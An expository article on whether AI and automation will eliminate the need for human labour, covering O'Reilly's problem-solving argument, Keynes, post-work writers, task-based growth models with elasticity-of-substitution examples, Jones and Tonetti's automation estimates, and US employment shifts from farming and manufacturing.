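# Automated production and the need for human labour in problem-solving work

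## The argument that work will last as long as problems do

Automation means using machines, including software, to do tasks that people used to do. In 1811 weavers in Nottinghamshire wrecked the looms that threatened their livelihood, and people have worried ever since that enough automation would leave workers with nothing to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the worry, because software can now do office and research work in addition to factory work. One popular reply is that much work exists to solve problems, and many problems remain, so people should still have plenty to do. Most people in rich countries do not make goods. They nurse, teach, repair, plan and study things, and much of what they do is needed because something is wrong and somebody wants it put right.

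The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly makes this argument in chapter 14 of his book *WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us* (2017). He quotes the entrepreneur Nick Hanauer: "We won't run out of work until we run out of problems." O'Reilly then lists problems that remain. The world has to rebuild its energy systems to deal with climate change. It faces new infectious diseases, and a growing number of old people with fewer young ones to support them. Cities need new infrastructure, and many people lack clean water. Nine billion people will want food, clothes and entertainment.

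In *Scenario Planning for AI and the "Jobless Future"*, published in April 2026, he repeated his position that AI will add to human work rather than replace it as long as there are unsolved problems and people nobody serves. Others still disagree about how AI will affect employment. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports Cowen's view that the problem will be adjustment rather than mass unemployment. Three months later, Preston Fore (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, reported the opposite forecast from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks the technology giants are betting on AI to replace a lot of workers. Hinton added that nobody has any idea what will happen ten years out.

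A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A receptionist at a dental surgery, for example, books appointments, sends reminders, takes payments and calms nervous patients. If the surgery installs an online system to handle booking, the receptionist still has a job with the other three tasks, and may be busier than before if easier booking brings in more patients.

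### Keynes and the post-work writers

The British economist John Maynard Keynes held a version of the view that O'Reilly was writing against. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that humanity would solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within about a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. Living standards in the leading countries would by then be between four and eight times as high. Quite soon, he thought, people might do all farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the effort they were used to. He expected some "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he considered this "a temporary phase of maladjustment". Afterwards people would have leisure, and their main difficulty would be learning to enjoy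 it.

Farming, mining and manufacture all produce physical goods, and Keynes offered no such estimate for nursing or teaching. His case for a future with little work rests at least as much on a claim about needs. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, but thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs well enough to prefer spending their energy on non-economic purposes.

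O'Reilly agrees with much of Keynes's argument. He thinks the economic problem is soluble, borrows the phrase about temporary maladjustment to describe present troubles, and shares Keynes's interest in what people would do with their freedom. He also presents Keynes as someone who did not believe that humans would run short of work, which is a generous reading. In the passage O'Reilly quotes, Keynes is attacking pessimism about living standards. Keynes did expect work to run short, so he wanted people to share what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The two men agree about the transition but disagree about what follows it. Keynes comes closer to O'Reilly late in his essay, when he says it will remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it has stopped being reasonable for oneself. Helping others could still require a lot of work if, for example, they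 have no clean water.

The predicted fifteen-hour week has not arrived, and the economist Kaushik Basu, in *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, judges the prediction very inaccurate. By O'Reilly's figures, the average American man worked 62 hours a week in 1870 and just over 40 in 1960, and the number has hardly changed since. That is some evidence that people keep finding work to pay each other for, but it is weaker than it looks, because O'Reilly also suggests that workers lost bargaining power and that companies took the gains as profit instead of granting shorter hours.

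The modern heirs of Keynes's forecast go by the name of post-work writers. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, in *Inventing the Future* (2015), call for full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no duty to work) and a change in how people think about work. They want machines to produce "all necessary goods and services". The last two words matter here, because it is no answer to Srnicek and Williams to point out that most people work in services. They are also making a demand more than a forecast. They cite estimates that machines could take over between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs, and treat the range as the outer limit of a political project. In practice they expect some human labour to continue for technical, economic and ethical reasons. (Helen Hester and Will Stronge, who are post-work writers themselves, object when critics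 boil the whole school down to this book and one by Paul Mason.)

A blog essay, The Elysian's *Automation has already taken our jobs*, answers Srnicek and Williams with a historical version of O'Reilly's point. It argues that once machines had taken over much of the farming, digging and assembling, people were free to discover antibiotics and invent vaccines, cars and aeroplanes. This is true, but no machine at that time could have discovered an antibiotic.

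The economist David Spencer, in *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026), thinks that both defenders and critics of work generalise too much about it. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson regard work as meaningful, so they want to steer technology towards protecting it. Post-work writers regard it as mostly meaningless and want to get rid of it. Spencer replies that work can stunt people or be a major source of their well-being, depending on the job and on who controls it, and that technology could make work both shorter and better. His criticism helps to separate the question of whether anyone needs people to work from the question of whether working is good for them, which the debate tends to confuse. O'Reilly's argument, taken at face value, is about the first question. If a job exists because a disease needs curing, then a machine that cures it sooner is good news, however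 the researchers feel about losing the work.

### Four premises

Hanauer's line is a slogan. Spelled out, the argument behind it needs four premises:

1. Most work is not goods production.
2. Much of it is problem-solving work, whose purpose is to remove a problem such as a disease or carbon emissions, whatever mix of thinking, care and physical labour that takes.
3. Problems will not run out.
4. Solving problems takes human labour.

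The conclusion is that human labour will stay needed, even if machines make all the goods.

Employment figures for rich countries leave little doubt that most work is not goods production. O'Reilly cites a study of British census data by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which caring jobs rose from 1.1 per cent of employment in 1871 to 12.2 per cent in 2011.

Whether much of the rest solves problems depends on what counts as a problem. The argument draws on *Capitalism Redefined*, in which Nick Hanauer and Eric Beinhocker define prosperity as the accumulation of solutions to human problems, from a cure for a deadly disease to a crunchier potato chip. Such a broad definition does no harm to their aim of finding a better measure of progress than gross domestic product. But it defeats the argument about work, because if every product is a solution, then a potato-chip factory does problem-solving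 work, and a factory that runs without people has solved its problem without them. The narrower definition in the list above preserves the contrast between solving problems and producing goods, but some cases don't fit it neatly. O'Reilly's list includes feeding and clothing people and rebuilding cities, which is largely goods production. Some service work also mainly deals with problems that other service work has created. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that AI has made it easier to file lawsuits, which means more work for lawyers.

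The relevant evidence that problems will not run out is the state of the world, including how many people are ill, how much carbon dioxide is emitted, and who lacks safe water. Some writers base the claim on human nature instead. A contributor to the economics website Econlib (2026) argues that desire is unlimited and that AI will therefore never end the scarcity that makes people work. Keynes would have said that only relative needs are unlimited. But O'Reilly's argument doesn't depend on unlimited desire, because illness and thirst involve absolute needs in Keynes's sense, and the world is far from satisfying them. Solutions also create new problems. Hanauer and Beinhocker mention air conditioning, which contributes to global warming. Problems therefore seem unlikely to run out for decades at least.

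The remaining premise is that solving problems takes human labour. If machines did the solving, the conclusion could be false even if every other premise were true. This is also the premise that O'Reilly's book supports least. He finds it hard to imagine that eliminating disease won't provide plenty of work for humans, but he grants that the great tasks of this century may take fewer human hours. On the ageing of rich societies, a growing and unsolved problem, he suggests that there may be too few people to provide care and that machines may have to fill the gap.

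O'Reilly offers the historical example of Dorothy Vaughan, who supervised a segregated group of Black women mathematicians doing calculations by hand for the American space programme. In the film *Hidden Figures*, whose retelling he admits is romanticised, Vaughan sees an IBM 7090 computer arrive, learns the programming language FORTRAN and teaches it to her staff, who end up in jobs that had not existed before. The economist Daniel Susskind, author of *A World Without Work*, accepts that this has been the usual pattern. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he explains that machines substitute for people at some tasks but complement them by raising demand for tasks that nobody has automated. The complementing effect has been stronger since modern growth began, but Susskind expects it to weaken gradually during this century as machines take on more of the tasks that growth creates demand for.

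The dental surgery shows how this could happen. Cheaper booking brought in more patients, which gave the receptionist more reminders, payments and nervous patients to deal with. If software now did those things as well, a surgery with twice as many patients would need more software, and the patients' unmet need for dentistry would create no work for the receptionist.

Susskind adds that people tend to confuse a problem with the human way of solving it. Accountants have often told him that their clients come for the personal touch. He answers that the clients come to get their taxes done, and would switch to a cheaper service if it were as good. He allows for exceptions. Diners at fine restaurants have felt short-changed on learning that a capsule machine made their coffee, although people struggle to tell the difference in blind tests. The diners were paying for the barista as well as the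 drink. Parents may feel the same way about a teacher, or patients about the person caring for them.

Narayanan makes a stronger case for the premise than O'Reilly did in 2017. Economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work the "lump-of-labour fallacy". Narayanan points out that AI came close to matching human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is no limit to how much people might want translated. He also thinks the bottleneck is often in a part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. In software, writing code was perhaps a third of the work, and people still have to decide what to build, then test it, deliver it and answer for it. In medicine, clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and often need thousands of participants.

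The translators are evidence about jobs, but a slow clinical trial is evidence that a cure takes time and patients, not that it takes many workers. Narayanan also says his argument holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, though he doubts that any single laboratory advance would suddenly put everyone out of work.

O'Reilly's 2026 essay supplies an economic mechanism that the book lacked. It draws on a draft paper by Garicano, Li and Wu that models jobs as bundles of tasks. In the model, workers are hard to replace when their tasks are hard to separate. If the tasks are easy to separate, AI cuts employment only once lower prices no longer raise demand much; until then, higher productivity can go into producing more. Testing the premise therefore means finding out which tasks machines can do and at what cost, how much more people buy when a service gets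 cheaper, and whether they want a human to provide it. The answers may differ between fields such as radiology, wind power and mathematics.

### What "needed" can mean

The word "needed" is ambiguous in the conclusion that human labour will be needed. It may mean that the labour is technically required, so that the problem stays unsolved without people. It may mean that the labour is worth paying a living wage for. Or it may mean that others would miss the labour if it stopped, which is the sense the economist Pascual Restrepo uses when he argues that our work would not be missed once machines can do everything. In an ordinary job today all three are usually true at once, which is partly why Hanauer's line sounds obvious.

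The need for labour does not always match the willingness to pay for it, though. O'Reilly asks why society expects people to care for children and the old for little or no pay when the work is so valuable. Families could not do without this labour, yet it often pays no living wage. Conversely, customers will pay for a barista even though a machine can make the coffee. In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams describe a less cheerful possibility, in which some firms keep people in tasks that a machine could do because the people cost less. That labour is not technically necessary, and it survives only while wages stay low. Srnicek and Williams would raise the minimum wage partly to eliminate it.

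O'Reilly recognises that needed work may not be paid, so he distinguishes work from jobs. He notes that Hanauer promised we won't run out of work but didn't mention jobs. O'Reilly considers a job an artificial construct through which companies and other institutions parcel out work to people who apply for it. Work may go undone because a company won't hire until it is sure of its customers, or because it cuts staff when the stock market will reward it for doing so. Keynes called this "the enormous anomaly of unemployment in a world full of wants". There may be no customer for solving some problems, such as carbon emissions, unless a government creates one.

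This makes Hanauer's promise smaller than it sounds, because on O'Reilly's definition a world full of problems has work in it even if nobody earns a living from that work. O'Reilly acknowledges this, and much of his chapter is about other ways to get money to people, including a basic income, shorter hours for the same pay and better wages for care. Even if jobs never run out, he writes, we must still ask "what sort of lives those jobs will pay for".

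## How economists model automation task by task

Whether solving problems takes human labour depends on which tasks machines take over, and on what then happens to the value of the tasks left to people. The standard growth models of the twentieth century can't address either question. In Robert Solow's model, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises, output comes from a stock of capital and a quantity of labour, each of one uniform kind, and better technology makes them more productive at everything. A welding robot doesn't fit this model, because it takes over the welding without changing how good welders are at it.

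### Which tasks go to machines

In a task-based model, production is a list of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. Labour can do each of these tasks, and so can capital, which here includes software, once somebody has invented the right machine.

Firms choose between the two by cost. Suppose a worker completes ℓ units of a task in an hour and earns a wage w, while a machine completes k units and costs r an hour. The machine gets the task when it does at least as much per pound:

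k / r ≥ ℓ / w

If the receptionist at the dental surgery makes ten bookings an hour and earns £15 an hour, each booking costs £1.50. An online system that handled only eight an hour but cost £6 an hour to run would cut that to 75p, so the surgery would buy it even though it is slower. If receptionists earned £5 an hour, a booking by hand would cost 50p and the surgery would have no reason to switch.

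In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) built a theory of growth around inventions that save labour but need more capital. In his model, only countries with high productivity adopt these inventions, and adoption widens the productivity gap between countries. A machine that replaces a receptionist saves more money where wages are higher, so it may pay for itself in a rich country but not in a poor one.

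Economists still had to work out which tasks a computer could do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and complement them in "nonroutine problem-solving" and complex communication. This is close to O'Reilly's premise that solving problems takes people. Their division made sense when programmers had to write down every rule a computer followed. Machine-learning systems remove that limit by learning patterns from examples, so the cost rule has held up better than the 2003 list of tasks assigned to people.

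Acemoglu and Restrepo, in papers from 2018 and 2019, turned these ideas into a general account of what technology does to the demand for labour. They measure demand by the wage bill, which is everything employers pay for labour, and split it in two:

wage bill = value of output × labour share

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Automation has a displacement effect, which lowers the labour share because machines do some of what people did. It also has a productivity effect, in which lower costs increase output and so raise the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. If the labour share drops from 65 to 60 per cent, for instance, output has to grow by a little over 8 per cent to keep total wages the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that some technologies will fall short of this, because a machine that is only slightly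 better than the low-paid workers it displaces removes a lot of work and adds little output.

The remaining effect comes from new tasks, in which people at first do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it the reinstatement effect because it brings labour back into production, and in their model it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour. For example, railways created work for conductors and engineers, computers created work designing and securing databases, and Dorothy Vaughan's staff went from calculating by hand to programming. Without new tasks, people would have been confined to a shrinking set of old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo credit new tasks with keeping the labour share roughly stable in the past, and a large part of recent job growth has been in occupations with new titles or duties. But they estimate that in the United States, displacement was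 stronger and reinstatement weaker in the three decades before 2019 than in the decades before that.

### How far one task can make up for another

The model still needs a rule for how tasks combine into output. Economists usually write it as

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and the α's are weights for their importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If one task's relative price falls by 1 per cent, buyers use roughly σ per cent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, this increase in quantity is smaller than the fall in price, so buyers spend a smaller share of their money on the task that became cheaper and a larger share on the other. When σ is above 1, the shares move the other way.

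A small economy with two equally important tasks shows how much depends on this. People keep doing one unit of one task, while machines do more and more of the other.

| Units of the machine task | Output if σ = 0.5 | People's share of income | Output if σ = 2 | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 4.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30 | 9% |
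| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | Unlimited | 0% |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of machine work can lift output above 2, because the amount of human work is limited. This makes the human task a bottleneck task, one that holds back total output unless it expands too. Nearly all the income goes to the people who do it. When σ is 2, abundant machine work can replace human work. Suppose machines are doing 100 units and everybody stops work. If σ is 0.5, output falls to zero. If σ is 2, it falls only from 30 to 25, because most production no longer requires people.

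A smaller share does not necessarily make people poorer. In the same example with σ at 2, their share falls from 50 to 9 per cent, but output grows thirtyfold, so their income rises from 0.5 to about 2.75. In the fuller model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI lowers the labour share whenever σ between labour and AI is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a shrinking share of the total. In all these cases, their wage is protected because the task they do has not been automated.

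### Baumol's cost disease

With σ below 1, the model produces Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When productivity grows slowly in a service and fast in the rest of the economy, the relative cost of the service rises. Suppose labour is the only input, and a worker can either make ten chairs in a day or look after five patients. Caring for one patient then costs as much as two chairs. If better tools let chair makers produce forty chairs a day, hospitals have to match what the chair makers earn or lose their nurses. Caring for one patient then costs as much as eight chairs, even though each nurse still looks after five patients a day.

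How much people spend on each depends on σ. When productivity in chairs rises by a factor g and productivity in nursing doesn't change, spending on nursing relative to chairs changes by the factor g^(1−σ). If σ is 0.5, the fourfold improvement doubles it. An economy that used to divide its money equally would now spend two thirds on nursing, and since labour is the only cost, two thirds of the workers would be nurses. If σ were 2, spending on nursing would fall to a fifth, because people would buy chairs instead. (The word "disease" is a little unfair. A day's labour still pays for as much nursing as it ever did, and for four times as many chairs.)

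Growing incomes can push in the same direction. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes, richer households may not want more cars or fridges, but they are likely to want more health care, on which spending grows faster than income. So even if the number of people who are ill stays the same, there are two reasons to expect progress in making goods to move people into services such as nursing.

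The pattern holds only for tasks that people keep. Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the labour share has both forces in it:

labour share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × (m/h)^(1−σ))

Γ (gamma) is roughly the fraction of tasks that people do, m is the cost of a unit of machine work, and h is the cost of a unit of human work. If people do half the tasks and the two costs are equal, the labour share is 50 per cent. If the cost of machine work then falls to a quarter of its original level and σ is 0.5, the labour share rises to 67 per cent, as in Baumol's story. But if the cheaper machines also take over one third of the tasks that people were doing, Γ falls from a half to a third and the labour share returns to 50 per cent. If machines take over more tasks than that, the labour share falls below 50 per cent.

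Whether the spread of automation to more tasks outweighs the Baumol effect depends on why machines improve. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that it does when machines improve by accumulating data. Capital's share of income then rises even though the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) therefore does not guarantee workers a growing share of income, and anyone relying on the Baumol effect has to say which tasks people will continue to do.

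### What happens when half the tasks become free

How much a bottleneck matters for workers is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose labour is still the only input, σ is below 1, and machines begin to do some of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If those tasks had accounted for a share s of total costs, then s is also the fraction of workers who lose their tasks, because all costs are wages.

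When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative, so a task in unlimited supply adds nothing to the sum inside the brackets of the output formula. (For σ = 0.5, each term is a weight divided by an amount, and dividing by an unlimited amount gives zero.) Each task's part of that sum equals its share of costs, so a fraction 1 − s of the sum is left. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the growth in output if the displaced workers sit idle:

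output rises by the factor (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If they move to the remaining tasks instead, the workforce there grows from a fraction 1 − s of all workers to all of them. Every remaining task expands by the factor 1/(1 − s), and so does output, on top of the first gain:

output rises by the factor (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

When machines do half the tasks for free and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output doubles if the displaced workers stay idle and quadruples if they move to the remaining tasks. The difference widens as machines take over more tasks. When machines do 95 per cent of the work by cost and σ is 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level if the displaced workers stay idle, and to about 72 times if they all move to the remaining 5 per cent.

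The wages in this example support O'Reilly's view. Each worker earns four times the old wage, whether half the workers share an output of 2 while the rest are idle or everybody works and shares an output of 4. Idle workers could earn four times their former pay by taking up a remaining task, and employers would want to hire them. Human labour in this economy is technically required and well paid, and its absence would be a serious loss.

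Much of the optimistic result depends on three assumptions. The first is that all workers are alike, so a former bookkeeper can immediately rewire a house or run a kindergarten. The second is that machines are free to use, so their owners receive none of the income. The third is that another hour of labour is always useful in a remaining task, which is true of nursing but less obviously true of waiting five years to see whether a treatment has worked.

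### Infinite software

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses similar arithmetic to explain why AI may raise incomes slowly. He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

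Jones told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that infinite software would make the United States "just 2% richer". Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, and the formula for idle workers gives the same result when s is 0.02 and σ is 0.5. With the lower σ of 0.3 that Jones prefers elsewhere, the gain is under 1 per cent. If the 2 per cent were all wages and the programmers found other work, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4 per cent.

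The 2 per cent estimate covers only the tasks that software already does, so it is not a forecast about AI. It leaves out the effect of software taking on new tasks, such as a lawyer's or a chemist's work.

A broader version of the exercise assumes that machines do all the work a person could do remotely with a computer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that this is half of all labour, or a third of the economy, and find a gain of about 18 per cent with σ at 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an account of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives 19 per cent for replacing all cognitive labour. These figures, too, assume that displaced workers stay idle, which is partly why they are low. If the remaining tasks were as valuable as the model implies, one would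 expect the displaced workers to move into them.

### Seventy years of automation in the United States

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have also tried to measure how much of past growth automation explains. Their draft of March 2026, which they describe as preliminary, covers American private business from 1950 to 2023, farming over nearly the same period, and the computer, motor vehicle, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017. They combine official figures on output, capital and labour with an estimate of how many tasks machines did in each decade, and work out how fast machines and people must have improved at their tasks.

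Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Part of their evidence for a low value comes from statistical studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which nearly always find an elasticity below 1. A survey by Gechert and colleagues puts the mean at 0.3, and two other recent studies give estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits for σ because the measured elasticity also includes firms' freedom to switch tasks from people to machines. This switching makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

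The other evidence is what businesses pay for computers. A chip now holds 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of income that goes to information technology rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. With σ above 1, such a large fall in the price of computing should have raised the share. In the model, the new tasks that computers took on during those years should have raised it too. However, the series comes from data published in 2024 and misses the most recent spending on AI, and it covers computers that mostly ran instructions written by programmers.

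Jones and Tonetti find that switching a task from a worker to a machine does not in itself add to growth. A firm makes the switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the firm saves no money at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than in 1950. They estimate that in private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

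To measure how much automating new tasks mattered, they imagine that American firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950. Machines still improve as fast as they really did, but only at the tasks they already had. Without new automation, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (the output that extra labour and capital don't account for) between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Machines would have become superb at a third of the tasks, but the remaining tasks would have limited growth. The loss is 28 per cent for farming and 57 per cent for motor vehicles, where the freeze begins in 1987.

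The task count is the weak spot. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but decided this would take too long and used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They told it to list at least 100 essential tasks per industry that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period, and to judge whether machines did each one in each decade, with percentages for partial cases. By this count, machines did about 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

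They call the measurement "heroic", and their own checks show that the result depends heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. The result also depends on σ, with the 87 per cent falling to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and rising to an implausible 134 per cent if σ is 0.5. The headline figure has also changed between drafts. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that the two economists gave in February 2026, reports that automation accounted for around half of past growth. It seems safe to conclude that giving more tasks to machines was important for growth, but unwise to rely on the exact percentage.

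The history is somewhat encouraging for workers because, if the count is roughly right, machines took over most of the tasks of 1950 and Americans did not run out of paid work. But the model has a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise. Jones and Tonetti treat a tractor with satellite navigation as a new way to do an old task, tilling the soil. They explain that when every task is essential, adding another could easily lower output, because it too could hold production back. In their account, people stay employed by concentrating on the old tasks that machines haven't taken over.

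### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti let research feed back into automation. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more research. They run the model at two speeds. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

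If historical trends continue, American growth rises from 2 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been without any acceleration. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth is above 6 per cent by 2030 and close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Nobody expects this to happen, but it follows mathematically when growth keeps feeding on itself. Jones's slides from May have a slightly faster version, with growth of 13 per cent in 2040.

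Each simulation has three possible outcomes, depending on what happens to the last tasks. If people permanently keep 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and workers earn everything. Growth also drops to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, because Baumol's disease then limits growth across the whole economy. If machines eventually take every task, capital earns everything, and this case needs separate treatment. If the human fraction keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, capital's share settles at a little over a third, about where it is now.

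In the slow simulation, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. During that time, nobody could tell from growth or income statistics whether human work would last, even though workers could be heading towards all of the national income or none of it.

### Objections to the slow forecasts

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) replies to an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which AI raises output by just 4 per cent by 2040. Coey considers the paper a reasonable account of past growth, but sees little in the model that is specific to AI. In the equations, a new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that companies would in reality have every reason to aim their research at the bottleneck tasks.

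This objection is serious because the model itself supports it. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people become more and more expensive, and under the cost rule a high wage makes a machine worth buying. A firm has much more reason to replace a receptionist who earns £60 an hour than one who earns £5. The scarcity that gives people good wages therefore also makes their tasks the most profitable ones to automate next. Inventors may not succeed, since some tasks may have resisted automation for reasons that money can't fix.

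Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI that improves AI, because it has only one general stock of ideas. He suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment and who would take on the tasks that slow-growing human labour now holds back. He also suggests allowing people and AI to do a task together, as they often do, whereas Jones and Tonetti have either a person or a machine do it. If machines raise people's productivity at the bottlenecks, growth could be faster without anyone losing the task. He concedes that suggesting these extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

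Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor and heard Jones speak in 2026, accepts much of the framework but disputes the dates. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. He argues that σ stops mattering for labour once the weak links are no longer human. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He adds that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of what general-purpose AI can do.

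He is right that we can infer little from the past rate of automation if the technology has changed in kind. His own date depends on robots being able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and his evidence for that is thinner. He cites some promising work on robot dexterity and claims that AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will generalise to physical tasks, but a job like rewiring an old building is very different from those benchmarks.

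McCluskey expects weak links to remain after 2030, but thinks they will mostly be things like energy. This matters more for O'Reilly's argument than the disagreement about growth rates does, because an economy can grow slowly for lack of electricity, land or raw materials, and such shortages don't by themselves create jobs. Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources among the things that AI won't create. Slow growth is therefore evidence that something is scarce, but not necessarily human labour.

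### The fourth premise in the model's terms

In the model, O'Reilly's premise that solving problems takes human labour holds when σ is below 1 among the tasks that go into solving a problem and machines do not take all of those tasks. If σ is above 1, enough machine work can make up for the missing human work. If machines take every task, a low σ still makes some task the bottleneck, but a machine does that task.

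Neither condition includes the number of problems to be solved. More disease may increase demand for medical research, but the cost rule still determines whether people or machines do it.

The value of σ may also differ from problem to problem, even if Jones and Tonetti are right about the economy as a whole. To fill a tooth, a dentist has to diagnose the decay, numb the tooth and drill precisely, and doing one of these very well doesn't make up for being unable to do another. But a cheap treatment that prevented tooth decay would replace all three. Tasks within one method of solving a problem tend to be complements, while different methods are substitutes. A machine that finds a better method can therefore make people unnecessary even if it never learns to do the tasks they did.

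Whether people can earn a living wage is a separate question from whether output depends on their labour. As the example with σ at 2 showed, people can earn more than before in a task that output no longer strictly depends on, provided that machines leave it to them. Pay therefore depends more on whether machines leave tasks to people than on σ. Those tasks must also be able to employ many people. If the only human task left in curing a disease is to approve the final design of a drug, the cure might need only a few afternoons of human labour.

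## Farming and manufacturing: where workers went when machines made the goods

Much of the automation of goods production has already happened, so there is a record of what became of the workers. In the eighteenth century, farming employed between 80 and 90 per cent of the American workforce. It now employs less than 2 per cent. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, imagines somebody going back to colonial New England to warn farm labourers about this. Machines will plant, harvest and thresh for them, and by 2001 a combine harvester will get through a million pounds of corn in eight hours. The labourers would probably expect to end up destitute while the owners of the machines took most of the income. (Benjamin Jones teaches at Northwestern University and is a different person from Charles Jones of Stanford.)

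Real income per American worker is about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century, and workers still receive about two thirds of national income. Companies such as John Deere profit from farm machinery, but they make up a tiny part of the economy.

### From farms to factories to services

Many of the people who left the land, or their children, went to work in factories. American manufacturing employment peaked in 1979 at about 19.5 million jobs. It was still about 19 million in 1990 and is now 12.6 million, although total employment has grown by more than a third since 1990. Imports as well as machines explain the fall, but factories clearly need fewer people for what they make. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to produce 16 per cent more in 2035 than in 2025 with almost the same number of workers.

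American statistics group mining, construction and manufacturing together as the goods-producing sector and count farming separately. The goods-producing sector had 20 per cent of jobs in 1990 and just under 18 per cent in 2000. By 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing had 7.4 per cent, construction 4.9 per cent and mining 0.3 per cent, which makes 12.6 per cent in all. Farming, with forestry and fishing, adds 0.9 per cent. (The older figures use a classification that put a few more industries under manufacturing, so the comparison is approximate.)

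These shares leave out the self-employed, who include many farmers and builders. A Bureau of Labor Statistics household survey counts them and puts about 17 per cent of non-farm workers in mining, construction and manufacturing. Depending on the method, making goods employs between about 13 and 18 per cent of working Americans. Many of these workers do not make the goods themselves. In one recent Bureau table, only 5.2 million of the 15.2 million people in manufacturing have production occupations, and managers and professionals outnumber the production workers.

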